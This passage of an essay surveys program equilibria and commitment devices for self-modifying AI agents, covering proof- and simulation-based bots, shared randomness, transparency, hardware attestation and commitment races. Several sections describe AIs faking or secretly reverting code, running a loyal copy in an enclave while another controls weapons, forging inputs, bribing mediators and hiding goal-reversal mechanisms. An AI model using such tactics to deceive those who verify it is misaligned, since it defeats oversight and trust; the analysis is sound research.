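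They also suggest a version for human institutions. Two organisations each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each inspects the other's rules and staff. Both then sign a statement predicting, based on the inspection records, that they will cooperate. The prediction is circular but correct, because each organisation's policy makes it cooperate once it reads the statement. Only the policies they adopted earlier bind the organisations, since the statement isn't a contract and includes no penalty.

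FairBot cooperates with differently worded programs, even ones in other programming languages, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and gets a payoff of 4 by defecting against CooperateBot. For the second check only, it uses a slightly stronger logic, which assumes that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption because proving that FairBot would defect requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation will fail, and an inconsistent logic would contain a proof of everything.

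The second weakness, which is more serious for today's AI agents, is that DupocBot defects against any program it cannot analyse, however cooperative that program is. This gives designers a reason to write clear code, but in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

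### Giving the benefit of the doubt

DupocBot has a mirror image that looks friendlier. CupodBot, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect:

```
CupodBot(other):
    search for a proof, up to k characters, that other defects against CupodBot
    if there is one: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. When *k* is large, however, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though two DupocBots cooperate. A proof that both CupodBots defect would make both of them defect, so, again by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both find it.

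A longer proof search can therefore make CupodBot worse off. Two CupodBots with very short searches would cooperate with each other, because they would miss the proof that makes more capable versions defect. But with a limit of *k* = 10 characters, CupodBot also cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects doesn't fit in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to switch from CupodBot's policy to DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings.

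CIMCIC, another of their programs, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other to move first. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

A program called DIMCID reverses the idea by defecting if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch and colleagues posed its game against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use Löb's theorem to show that this is wrong. If DIMCID could prove that it will defect, it could also prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect", because the "if" part would be false, and so it would defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows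 that such a proof exists and DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. The difficulty was that the proof system might treat the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" differently.

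Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system in which swapping the symbols for cooperation and defection throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so that statement becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot is trying to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, and each would have proved something false about the other. A sound system cannot prove false statements, so both searches fail. DupocBot then defects by default and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

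This holds for every value of *k*, so a longer search doesn't help CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The two programs are not an equilibrium, because CupodBot's owner would get 3 by submitting DupocBot instead.

### Running the other program

Simulation avoids the need for proofs if the programs can stop simulating each other at some point. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, achieves this with a small chance of cooperating outright:

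```
GroundedFairBot(other):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run other against GroundedFairBot and copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, but every run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. With ε = 5%, a chain lasts 20 runs on average. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates without running the other, and every earlier program copies that choice, so the two programs always cooperate.

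The chance of cooperating outright, ε, must be low enough that a program gains nothing by defecting. A program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε, which is at most 3 when ε is no more than ⅔. When ε is 5%, the defector averages 1.15. It can't do better by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real game, because it receives the same input in both and can't distinguish them.

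Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulation takes the place of the previous round, so the players get some of the benefits of repeated play even though they play only once. The program might therefore suit agents like the AIs in the lottery, whose fighters may not survive to play a second round.

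GroundedFairBot only has to run the other program, not understand how it works, so it can deal with neural networks that FairBot could not analyse. But like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot and gives up the extra payoff of 1 it could have gained by defecting.

Players who choose different designs can still cooperate. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that DupocBot, CIMCIC and GroundedFairBot all cooperate with one another, and that PrudentBot joins them if its second check tolerates GroundedFairBot's occasional cooperation with defectors. For example, when DupocBot plays GroundedFairBot, it cooperates if there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. Since a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates would guarantee that it does, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs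 cooperate. CliqueBot is the exception, because it defects against all the others and they defect against it.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is with commitment devices. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by submitting a different one.

### More than two programs

The proof-based design extends to a group. Each of the 100 AIs could submit a program that joins the lottery if it can prove that the other 99 will join. A proof that all 100 join would make all 100 join, so Löb's theorem applies as it does to two programs.

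This puts the unanimity clause from the signing agreement into code. A refuser can no longer hope that the other 99 will make a new agreement without it, because they have already submitted their programs and cannot renegotiate. The clause is still fragile, because one program too complex for the others to analyse stops the lottery.

Simulation is harder to extend to larger groups. If each program in a group of three stops with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number of runs tends to grow without limit unless ε is at least ½. Cooper and colleagues call this "a hydra of simulations". In a group of 100, ε would have to be about 99% to prevent this growth, and the programs would then cooperate with almost any program.

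A program could simulate just one of the others, but it may then be unable to determine who is to blame. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. If both cooperate, everyone gets 6, but a lone defector gets 11. Player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If Player 1's program simulates Player 2 and finds that Player 2 defects, it still can't determine whom to punish, because Player 2 may only be responding to a defection by Player 3.

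Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program decide how deep to go before it simulates anything. All the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each counts how many come before the first one below ε, and this count is the number of imaginary rounds it will look back on. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. There are two numbers before the 0.04, so each program looks back on two rounds:

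1. It runs all the programs on a list that begins with 0.04. They count no earlier rounds, so they act at once, which gives the first round.
2. It runs them on a list that begins 0.35, 0.04. They count one earlier round, simulate it and respond to it, which gives the second round.
3. It looks at both rounds and picks its real action.

Every simulation receives a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process has to end. A simulated program can't determine whether it is in the real game, because it has no access to the numbers missing from the front of its list. The programs repeat a lot of work, and with small values of ε the average running time is infinite. If they store and reuse results, each program needs to run only once per round, and the average becomes finite.

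All the programs have access to the same history, so each can identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can reach any average payoffs the players could achieve together, including by a joint lottery, if every player gets more than its security level and ε is small enough.

### Why a draft needs shared random numbers

That result allows joint lotteries because all the programs see the same random numbers. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only independent choices, and this restriction matters even with two players. In the earlier game where two players can fight or give way, a shared coin toss is worth 5 to each. If each program randomizes separately, sometimes both fight or both give way. The best equal payoff they can reach is then 3.125 each, when each fights with probability ⅝.

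The 100 AIs face the same problem. If each program privately decides to fight with 30% probability, the average number of fighters is 30, but there is a 46% chance that fewer than 30 fight and the community surrenders. At other times, more fight than are needed. This plan is worth about 62.5 to each agent, compared with 76 for a lottery that picks exactly 30 fighters. Raising the probability to about 36% makes a shortfall less likely and increases the value to nearly 69, the most the agents can get if they all decide privately with the same probability. The programs could avoid chance by naming 30 particular fighters, but each of those would get 20, less than the 50 it can secure by refusing.

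With a shared list of random numbers, each program can use the same number to pick the same 30 names. It fights if its name is picked, unless it detected a chosen program deserting in an earlier imaginary round, in which case it surrenders. With ε = 0.1, the programs check an average of nine earlier draws. A program written to desert whenever it is chosen goes undetected only if none of those draws picked it, which happens 27% of the time. Its owner then expects 85, as the only deserter in a loyal army, but otherwise gets 50. The average is about 59, so the owner does better to submit the loyal program and expect 76.

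Programs that rely on simulation may need shared randomness even when the plan itself involves no lottery. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, though at most two can do so, and those who cooperated get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, everybody gets 9. Two loyal pirates can therefore make defection unprofitable, but only if both hire a lawyer at the same time.

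Loyal programs that share random numbers detect the same simulated defection and act together. If their random numbers are private, their simulations may give different results. Pirate 1 can then submit a program that defects with probability ¾, written so that any simulation of it shows defection in either every simulated round or none. Each loyal program has a 75% chance of detecting the defection, but both detect it only 56% of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 if they respond by hiring lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, compared with the 10 it would get by cooperating.

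Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that relies only on simulation can fix this without shared randomness, as long as the programs don't punish each other by running forever. Each program simulates to a depth that depends on its private random numbers, and it can detect a defection only if it looks deeper than the defector did. If d is the greatest depth that Pirate 1's program reaches at least 75% of the time, Pirate 1 could choose to defect only when its program reaches depth d or beyond. To deter this, Pirate 2's program must reach depth d + 1 at least 75% of the time. But Pirate 2 could then defect at depth d + 1, and to deter that, Pirate 1's program would have to reach depth d + 2 at least 75% of the time, which is impossible because d is the greatest depth it reaches that often.

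CliqueBots do not have this problem, because each loyal program can detect at once that Pirate 1's text is different. The more robust designs can therefore reach fewer outcomes. Both kinds of design can reach the same outcomes in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The three-player example with the punisher is such a game, and private random numbers are enough there if ε is less than ⅙. The war is not such a game, because a tenth fighter adds nothing while a thirtieth adds a great deal.

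The AIs could generate the shared numbers themselves. As in the proof by Kalai and colleagues, each AI could write its own random number into an otherwise identical program, and the programs could add the numbers up. A program that only runs the others could not use this method, because it never reads the numbers in their code.

Wherever the numbers come from, the agents must submit their programs before anyone can know the result, just as Yudkowsky's AIs rewrite themselves before the draw.

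## Whether others can check the rewrite

In a program game, nobody can change a program once the others have read it. But an AI that can rewrite itself before the lottery can usually rewrite itself again afterwards. It could show the other 99 agents loyal code, then restore its old code if the lottery picks it. It could also show them one program and run another. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that commitments based on source code are problematic when others cannot fully inspect the code or its owner can modify it afterwards.

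A rewrite reassures the other agents only if they can work out from the code what the agent will do, the agent runs that code, and the code stays in force until the agreement ends. These requirements are separate, since an agent can publish a clear program that it never runs, or lock itself into a program that nobody else understands.

An imperfect check can still deter cheating. Suppose the army needs exactly 30 fighters, and the agents call off the war if they catch anyone with fake code before the draw. A cheat that plans to desert expects 85 if it goes unnoticed and 50 if it is caught, while an honest agent expects 76. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below about 26%, or below 56% if the community drafts five spare fighters. False alarms also matter, because if any rejection cancels the plan, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest agents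 does as much damage as the lost signatures did to the unanimous agreement.

### Deviations that nobody can see

Agents will often have only partial information about each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a "transparency map", a rule that determines what belief one player's program receives for each program the other player might submit. A belief is a list of probabilities over the opponent's possible programs. If the opponent submits DupocBot, for example, the program might receive "70% DupocBot, 20% CupodBot, 10% DefectBot". With full transparency, the belief puts 100% on the right program, as in an ordinary program game. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

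A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent finds out. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action the player might prefer, there must be a substitute program that takes that action on receiving that belief and gives the opponent the same belief as the original did. An AI that can secretly go back to its old code is in roughly this position.

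Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, reading code achieves nothing. The only outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which players don't randomise over programs, are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why:

1. Suppose that two programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium.
2. Player 1 replaces its program with one that defects but looks the same to Player 2.
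3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 now gets 4 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium after all.

The same substitution works in any game where a player's action is not its best reply to the other's. Both players must therefore choose best replies in a pure program equilibrium, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium is still an equilibrium outcome under every transparency map, because the players can submit programs that take those actions regardless of what the map reveals.

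The proof deals with one player at a time, so it also covers a case where only Player 1 can deviate undetectably, by switching programs in secret. Player 1 must still choose its best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Player 2 then does better by defecting too, no matter how open its own code is, so the two cannot cooperate.

The theorem is about two players, but the substitution does not depend on there being only two. If the lottery picks an AI that can secretly restore its old code, that AI can desert without changing how the other 99 programs behave, and it gets at least 50 instead of 20. All the agents can foresee this, so the lottery works as if there were no commitment, and they surrender.

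Testing a program does not necessarily solve the problem. If Player 2 sees only how Player 1's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Player 1 can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and behaves however Player 1 chooses on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter this only if a program cannot distinguish the real game from a test. GroundedFairBot's simulations meet this condition because the other program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game. A rehearsal of the draft would meet it only if the AIs could not tell that the war was imaginary.

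### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation depends on transparency in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Players chose from eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot, and four that simulate how the opponent would treat simpler programs. TitForTatBot, for instance, cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot.

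The beliefs spread some probability from the opponent's real program to similar ones. In one version of the experiment, two programs were similar if they took the same action against most of the eight programs. In the other, they were similar if a few edits could turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

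Each program also had a level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's exact identity. Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated every equilibrium at each step. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

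For beliefs based on behaviour, full cooperation became an equilibrium at these levels:

| Caution | Lowest transparency that allows full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The change was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. The pattern was similar when beliefs were based on the text of the code. Cooperation then required a transparency of only 0.07 at a caution of 0.5, but it also required full transparency at a caution of 1.

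Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the populations cooperated because cooperative programs earned more and spread. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. If the answer assumed here is wrong, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

These thresholds are probably too optimistic for agents with a reason to cheat. The eight programs are all noticeably different, and none is a copy of DupocBot with one line changed to make it defect, which is the kind of program a real cheat would look for. The experiment also matches the situation in the theorem only at zero transparency. At every higher level, each program produces a different belief, so an opponent that knew how the beliefs were constructed could work out from the belief which program it faced. The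 programs in the experiment don't try this and only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution level. The experiment therefore shows how much evidence cautious programs need when no program is disguised.

### Code that is easy to read

Even someone with an agent's complete source code cannot always predict what it will do. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The same limit applies to predicting cooperation. If a program cooperates only after finishing a long calculation, predicting whether it will cooperate requires knowing whether the calculation ever ends.

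This rules out a method that works for every program, but agents that want others to trust them can restrict themselves to designs that are easy to prove things about, just as engineers can build a bridge whose strength they know how to calculate. Agents that cannot or will not do this may miss out on cooperation, but the others can still cooperate among themselves.

An agent that rewrites itself as a very simple program may no longer be able to do anything difficult. It also needs to know which methods the other agents will use to read its code, and a form that suits one reader may not suit another. The agent can keep more of its abilities by leaving most of its code alone and adding one transparent routine, which takes control to carry out the agreement and hands it back at the end. However, the other side could exploit any bug in that routine.

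Such a routine would only partly solve the warriors' problem. It could guarantee that a fighter stays at its post, but hardly that it fights its best, because that depends on all the complicated reasoning the routine leaves alone. In the earlier example, half-hearted fighting made the plan worth 64 to each agent instead of 76. A community that can verify that fighters stay at their posts, but not how hard they fight, therefore loses 12 per agent, though it still does much better than by surrendering.

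Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that agents could all submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. They also compare the option of binding oneself to honesty with a spell that people can cast on themselves before a business negotiation to force themselves to tell the truth. Once such a spell exists, they argue, people will distrust anyone who doesn't use it. An AI that declined to make its code readable before a lottery might face the same suspicion, even if it only wanted to protect its trade secrets.

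### Proof of which program is running

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 LessWrong post, a commenter objected that an agent has no reason to believe the source code another agent sends it, because "any source code could be faked". Special hardware offers a partial answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called attestation:

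1. The program runs in an enclave, an isolated environment that the hardware protects from the rest of the computer.
2. The hardware produces a signed document with a fingerprint of the program and another of its input and output.
3. The verifier checks the signature against a key that the platform's operator or manufacturer has published.
4. The verifier calculates the fingerprint of the public source code and checks that it matches.

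If everything matches, and if the hardware is sound and its maker is honest, the verifier knows which program ran and what its inputs and outputs were. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have demonstrated several attacks on such enclaves. They add that an agent that promises to forget something could secretly keep a copy. An AI could similarly cheat by running a loyal version in an enclave while another version elsewhere controls its weapons. To prevent this, the community would need weapons that only the program in the enclave can control.

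Cryptography can provide similar evidence without special hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates that prove an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. Checking a certificate typically takes far less work than repeating the computation, and the chance of forging one is negligible under standard assumptions. But a certificate covers only a computation that has already happened, so it can't show that an AI that ran loyal code will keep running it.

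It also doesn't prove that the input was true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A certificate can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Suppose the fighters' code lets them lay down their arms if the enemy offers terms worth 90 to everyone. A fighter can forge such an offer, run its loyal code on it, prove that it did so, and stop fighting.

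In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) compare two approaches, building proof into a commitment or monitoring agents and penalising those that break their word. At the time, running a small language model the size of GPT-2 took 10 to 20 times as long with such a proof as without one, and most deployed systems relied on monitoring. They warn that penalties fail when breaking a commitment occasionally brings an enormous gain, and cite incidents that cost $20 million. A fighter on a suicide mission is such a case, because no penalty can leave it much worse off than keeping its word would.

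Agents that want to keep their code private might ask a mediator to vouch for it. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent could then bribe the mediator to misreport the code that agent is running. The mediator would risk little by lying, because no single agent could prove it. The agents would therefore have to trust the mediator instead of each other.

### Trusting one's own successor

Permanence is harder to check because it concerns code that doesn't exist yet. An AI that rewrites itself creates a successor, which may create another, and the agreement has to survive every step. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that trusting one's successor and trusting another agent are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs something as complex as itself to serve its goals, and it cannot fully predict what that thing will do. An AI offered a rewrite might as well evaluate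 the new code as it would an opponent's program in a game.

The post calls the mathematical form of this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the theorem that makes two DupocBots cooperate. An agent that insists on fully understanding its successor must choose one weaker than itself, and that successor must choose a weaker one still. The post expresses the hope that the theorem could help with self-modification as it does with cooperation. A companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, sketches a program that accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor will not lose in fewer steps than the program itself would. It does not have to prove that the successor will never lose. Under this rule, the program accepts itself, modifications of itself, and any program that it can prove is a winner.

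Commenters on the 2017 post pointed out an important difference between the two problems. An AI that builds its own successor can inspect every part of it in a test environment, so the AI needn't worry that the code is fake. It may still be unable to work out everything the code implies. Another commenter compared this with having children, since parents have at best a vague idea of what the person they create will want. The argument therefore applies to understanding code and predicting its future, but much less to finding out which code is running.

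A thorough rewrite gives some protection against further rewrites. An agent whose new code evaluates every option by the community's interest will evaluate a return to the old code the same way and reject it. But a rewrite may be less thorough than it looks. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that changes its goals to win its programmers' trust and later wonders whether its earlier self installed a hidden mechanism to change them back. It doesn't remember doing so, but its earlier self could have falsified its memories, so it uses considerable computing power to search for the mechanism. If an AI with full access to its own code can't be sure, the other 99 agents, who have less information, will find it even harder to check.

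Miller and colleagues argue that self-modification weakens reputation as a substitute for checking the rewrite. An agent that breaks a promise can rewrite itself afterwards so that future partners believe it again. It therefore loses less by cheating, and others have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation to keep it honest.

Rewrites that everyone accepts can also undo an agreement. In another of their examples, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. They ally, and each changes its goals to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the AI that originally wanted only paperclips now hates them.

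Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have added a clause to its first rewrite, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goals. A fighter could use the same clause without weakening the lottery. It still couldn't desert, because that would go against its new goals, but the community couldn't persuade it to accept a second rewrite that its old self would have refused. The other agents would have to check that the clause only blocks later rewrites and doesn't give the fighter a way to desert.

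### Letting somebody else enforce the agreement

Since an agent's code is so hard to check, the parties might prefer to check the agent's actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside an "Airlock", a program that controls the agent's only access to the outside world. Before every action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. This guarantee does not depend on the agent's code, so it holds however opaque the code is and however often the agent rewrites itself.

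Their example is a travel agency's AI that arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. When it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, it cannot prove that the booking respects the contract, so the booking does not go through. The Airlock also holds a fee of €300, which it releases once the AI proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa.

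The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of what each action does in the world. They also have to write a contract that says what they mean. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the scheme for one agent under one contract. They have not covered the conditions that link 100 agents.

Another problem with the lottery is that an Airlock can block an action but can't make an agent act. It could stop a fighter from leaving the battlefield, but not from standing there and doing nothing. The agents could each deposit something valuable and forfeit it if they fail to fight. The deposit would have to be worth more than 30 to an average fighter if the army has no fighters to spare, and more than 80 if it does. If a fighter expects to die, a deposit would motivate it only if the deposit went to something else it cares about, as with soldiers'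 pay.

A commenter on the 2017 post outlined how two AIs might avoid checking each other's code by building a third AI together. They would agree on a design that combines their goals, build it somewhere they can both watch, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and shut themselves down. Neither has to prove anything about its own code, because both can inspect the new AI as closely as an AI can inspect its own successor. But each still has to find out whether the other has handed over everything. Another commenter objected that one AI could cheat at the final step, when both are supposed to shut down at once, by staying on. The first commenter replied that an AI could devise a very secure process.

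Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers similar arrangements for the United States and China, which have no higher authority to enforce a deal between them. Each could install an AI that would damage its own side if that side broke the agreement. The other country would then need to verify that this AI works as described, which is the original problem "one layer removed". Alternatively, they could jointly build an army strong enough to punish either of them. This army would be an obvious target for capture by one side, though Forethought suggests that an AI jointly designed to control it could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The two countries would have to verify the AI before giving it the army, because afterwards neither could force it to accept another inspection.

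## When agents commit to rival plans

Suppose that two agents can rewrite themselves and prove to each other that the new code will last. They can then carry out any plan they agree on, but they may not agree. Each has its own plan, though both would rather follow the other's plan than have none. An agent can insist on its own plan or be willing to concede. If one insists and the other concedes, they follow the insister's plan. If both are willing to concede, they compromise. If both insist, they get no deal and may go to war:

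| | Agent 2 insists | Agent 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

An agent does better by insisting if the other concedes (7 instead of 5), and by conceding if the other insists (3 instead of 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In each, one agent insists and gets 7 while the other concedes and gets 3, but nothing in the game determines which agent gets the 7.

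In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random with the same odds. If the other agent insists with probability *p*, insisting is worth 7(1 − *p*) and conceding is worth 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 0.4, so both agents insist in 16% of meetings. Each agent's expected payoff is 4.2, compared with 5 from a guaranteed compromise. Conflict accounts for the whole loss, because every other outcome gives the pair a total of 10.

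The agents could agree to compromise, but an agent that expects to win won't see this as an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that both agents may expect to win, and that an agent may pretend to expect this to make the other give in.

### Racing to commit

As in Schelling's version of this game, the agent that commits first gets its plan, because the other then has to choose between 3 and 0. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents therefore have a reason to commit as soon as possible, even before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to. His argument is about "consequentialists", agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely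 to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats no matter how the threats came about.

Kokotajlo's "first" refers to what each agent knows about the other when it decides, not to clock time. An agent that reads the other's code and finds a commitment to insist will concede, even if it is the older of the two. An agent that commits without reading the other's code cannot be swayed by what it would have found. Being hard to influence can therefore help an agent, and learning about the other agent can put it at a disadvantage.

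Extra opportunities to commit make both agents worse off. Suppose that before the game, each agent has one chance to bind itself to insisting. If only one does so, the other finds out and concedes. If both do, they find out too late and fight. If both wait, they play the original game, which is worth 4.2 to each. In the equilibrium where they use the same odds, each binds itself 48% of the time and expects 3.62. A still earlier chance to commit lowers this further, because waiting is now worth less:

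| Chances to commit before the game | Meetings that end in conflict | Value to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 4.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 3.62 |
| 2 | 34% | 3.29 |
| 3 | 37% | 3.13 |

As the number of chances grows, the value falls towards 3, which is what an agent gets by conceding to an insister.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither agent means to exploit anyone. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains, as its threshold. When they meet many years later, each finds the other's demand outrageous, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

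One objection is that capable AIs would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that all the agents would benefit from thinking longer, but each benefits from committing before the others, so they may commit before they know enough to do it well. Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might only need to change its code. An AI may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He hopes that any AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much harm, but he wouldn't count on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

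An agent could try to protect itself by promising to insist only until it discovers that the other has committed too. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why it might not make this promise. If the other agent learns that this one will back down whenever their demands clash, it can demand as much as it likes. In the game above, the promise would save the agent from a payoff of 0 but let the other agent insist without risk.

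### Why updateless agents can still clash

An updateless agent, which picks the policy that looked best before it observed anything, may seem to have no need to race to commit first. It can adopt a policy of refusing unfair demands and stick to it, so another agent that understands this gains nothing by making one.

However, the other agent may have made its commitment before it understood this. Suppose each agent initially believes there is a 30% chance that the other will insist. Insisting is then worth 4.9 and conceding is worth 4.4, so each commits to insisting whatever it later observes. When they meet, each discovers that its estimate was wrong, but neither changes its policy, and both get 0. Either could have adopted a policy of conceding to agents that had already committed, but that would have given other agents a reason to commit to insisting against it. The agents are still playing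 the original game, except that they now choose policies instead of actions.

Exact copies with the same information can avoid this, because each compares 5 for conceding with 0 for insisting, and concedes.

Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making a large number of commitments all at once. No real agent can work out every consequence of its beliefs, so it has to decide how long to think before going updateless. If it stops early, its policies rest on poor guesses, but if it keeps thinking, it may learn of another agent's commitment and give in to it. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024) similarly argues that agents must trade the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of ignoring what they learn. Kokotajlo writes that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't actually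 commit to anything.

### Changing what one wants

An agent that can rewrite itself can also gain an advantage by changing its utility function. Suppose the two agents divide the gains using a simple version of the Nash bargaining solution, which picks whichever of the three agreements has the highest product of payoffs. The compromise scores 5 × 5 = 25 and each agent's own plan scores 7 × 3 = 21, so the agents compromise.

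Suppose that Agent 1 rewrites itself before the agents apply the rule. It still values its own plan at 7, but it values the compromise at only 4 and Agent 2's plan at 2. The compromise now scores 4 × 5 = 20, so Agent 1's plan wins with its unchanged score of 21. Judged by its original preferences, Agent 1 has raised its payoff from 5 to 7. Like Schelling's house buyer with his bet, it gains by making concessions worse for itself. Inspecting its code would not expose a lie, because it really has the new preferences.

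If both agents make this change, the compromise scores 4 × 4 = 16 and each plan scores 14, so they compromise after all. But each then has a reason to go further. If both end up preferring war to anything less than their own plan, no agreement satisfies them both, and they fight.

A fair-division rule for such agents should therefore leave them nothing to gain by changing their utility functions beforehand. One way is to predict how the agents would change them under an existing rule, apply that rule to the changed functions, and adopt the result. The agents would then have no reason to make the changes themselves. But the result may lack the properties that made the original rule fair, and it may be hard to work out because each agent's best change depends on the other's. Using the agents' original preferences instead would require knowing them, and an agent might have changed its preferences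 before anyone looked.

The agents could also toss a coin to decide whose plan to follow, and the toss is worth 5 to each. Like the equal lottery for warriors, the toss doesn't depend on their preferences, so they gain nothing by changing them. But an agent with a private option worth 6 will reject a coin toss or a compromise worth 5, even if its private option leaves the other agent with nothing.

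### Accepting less without rewarding the other side

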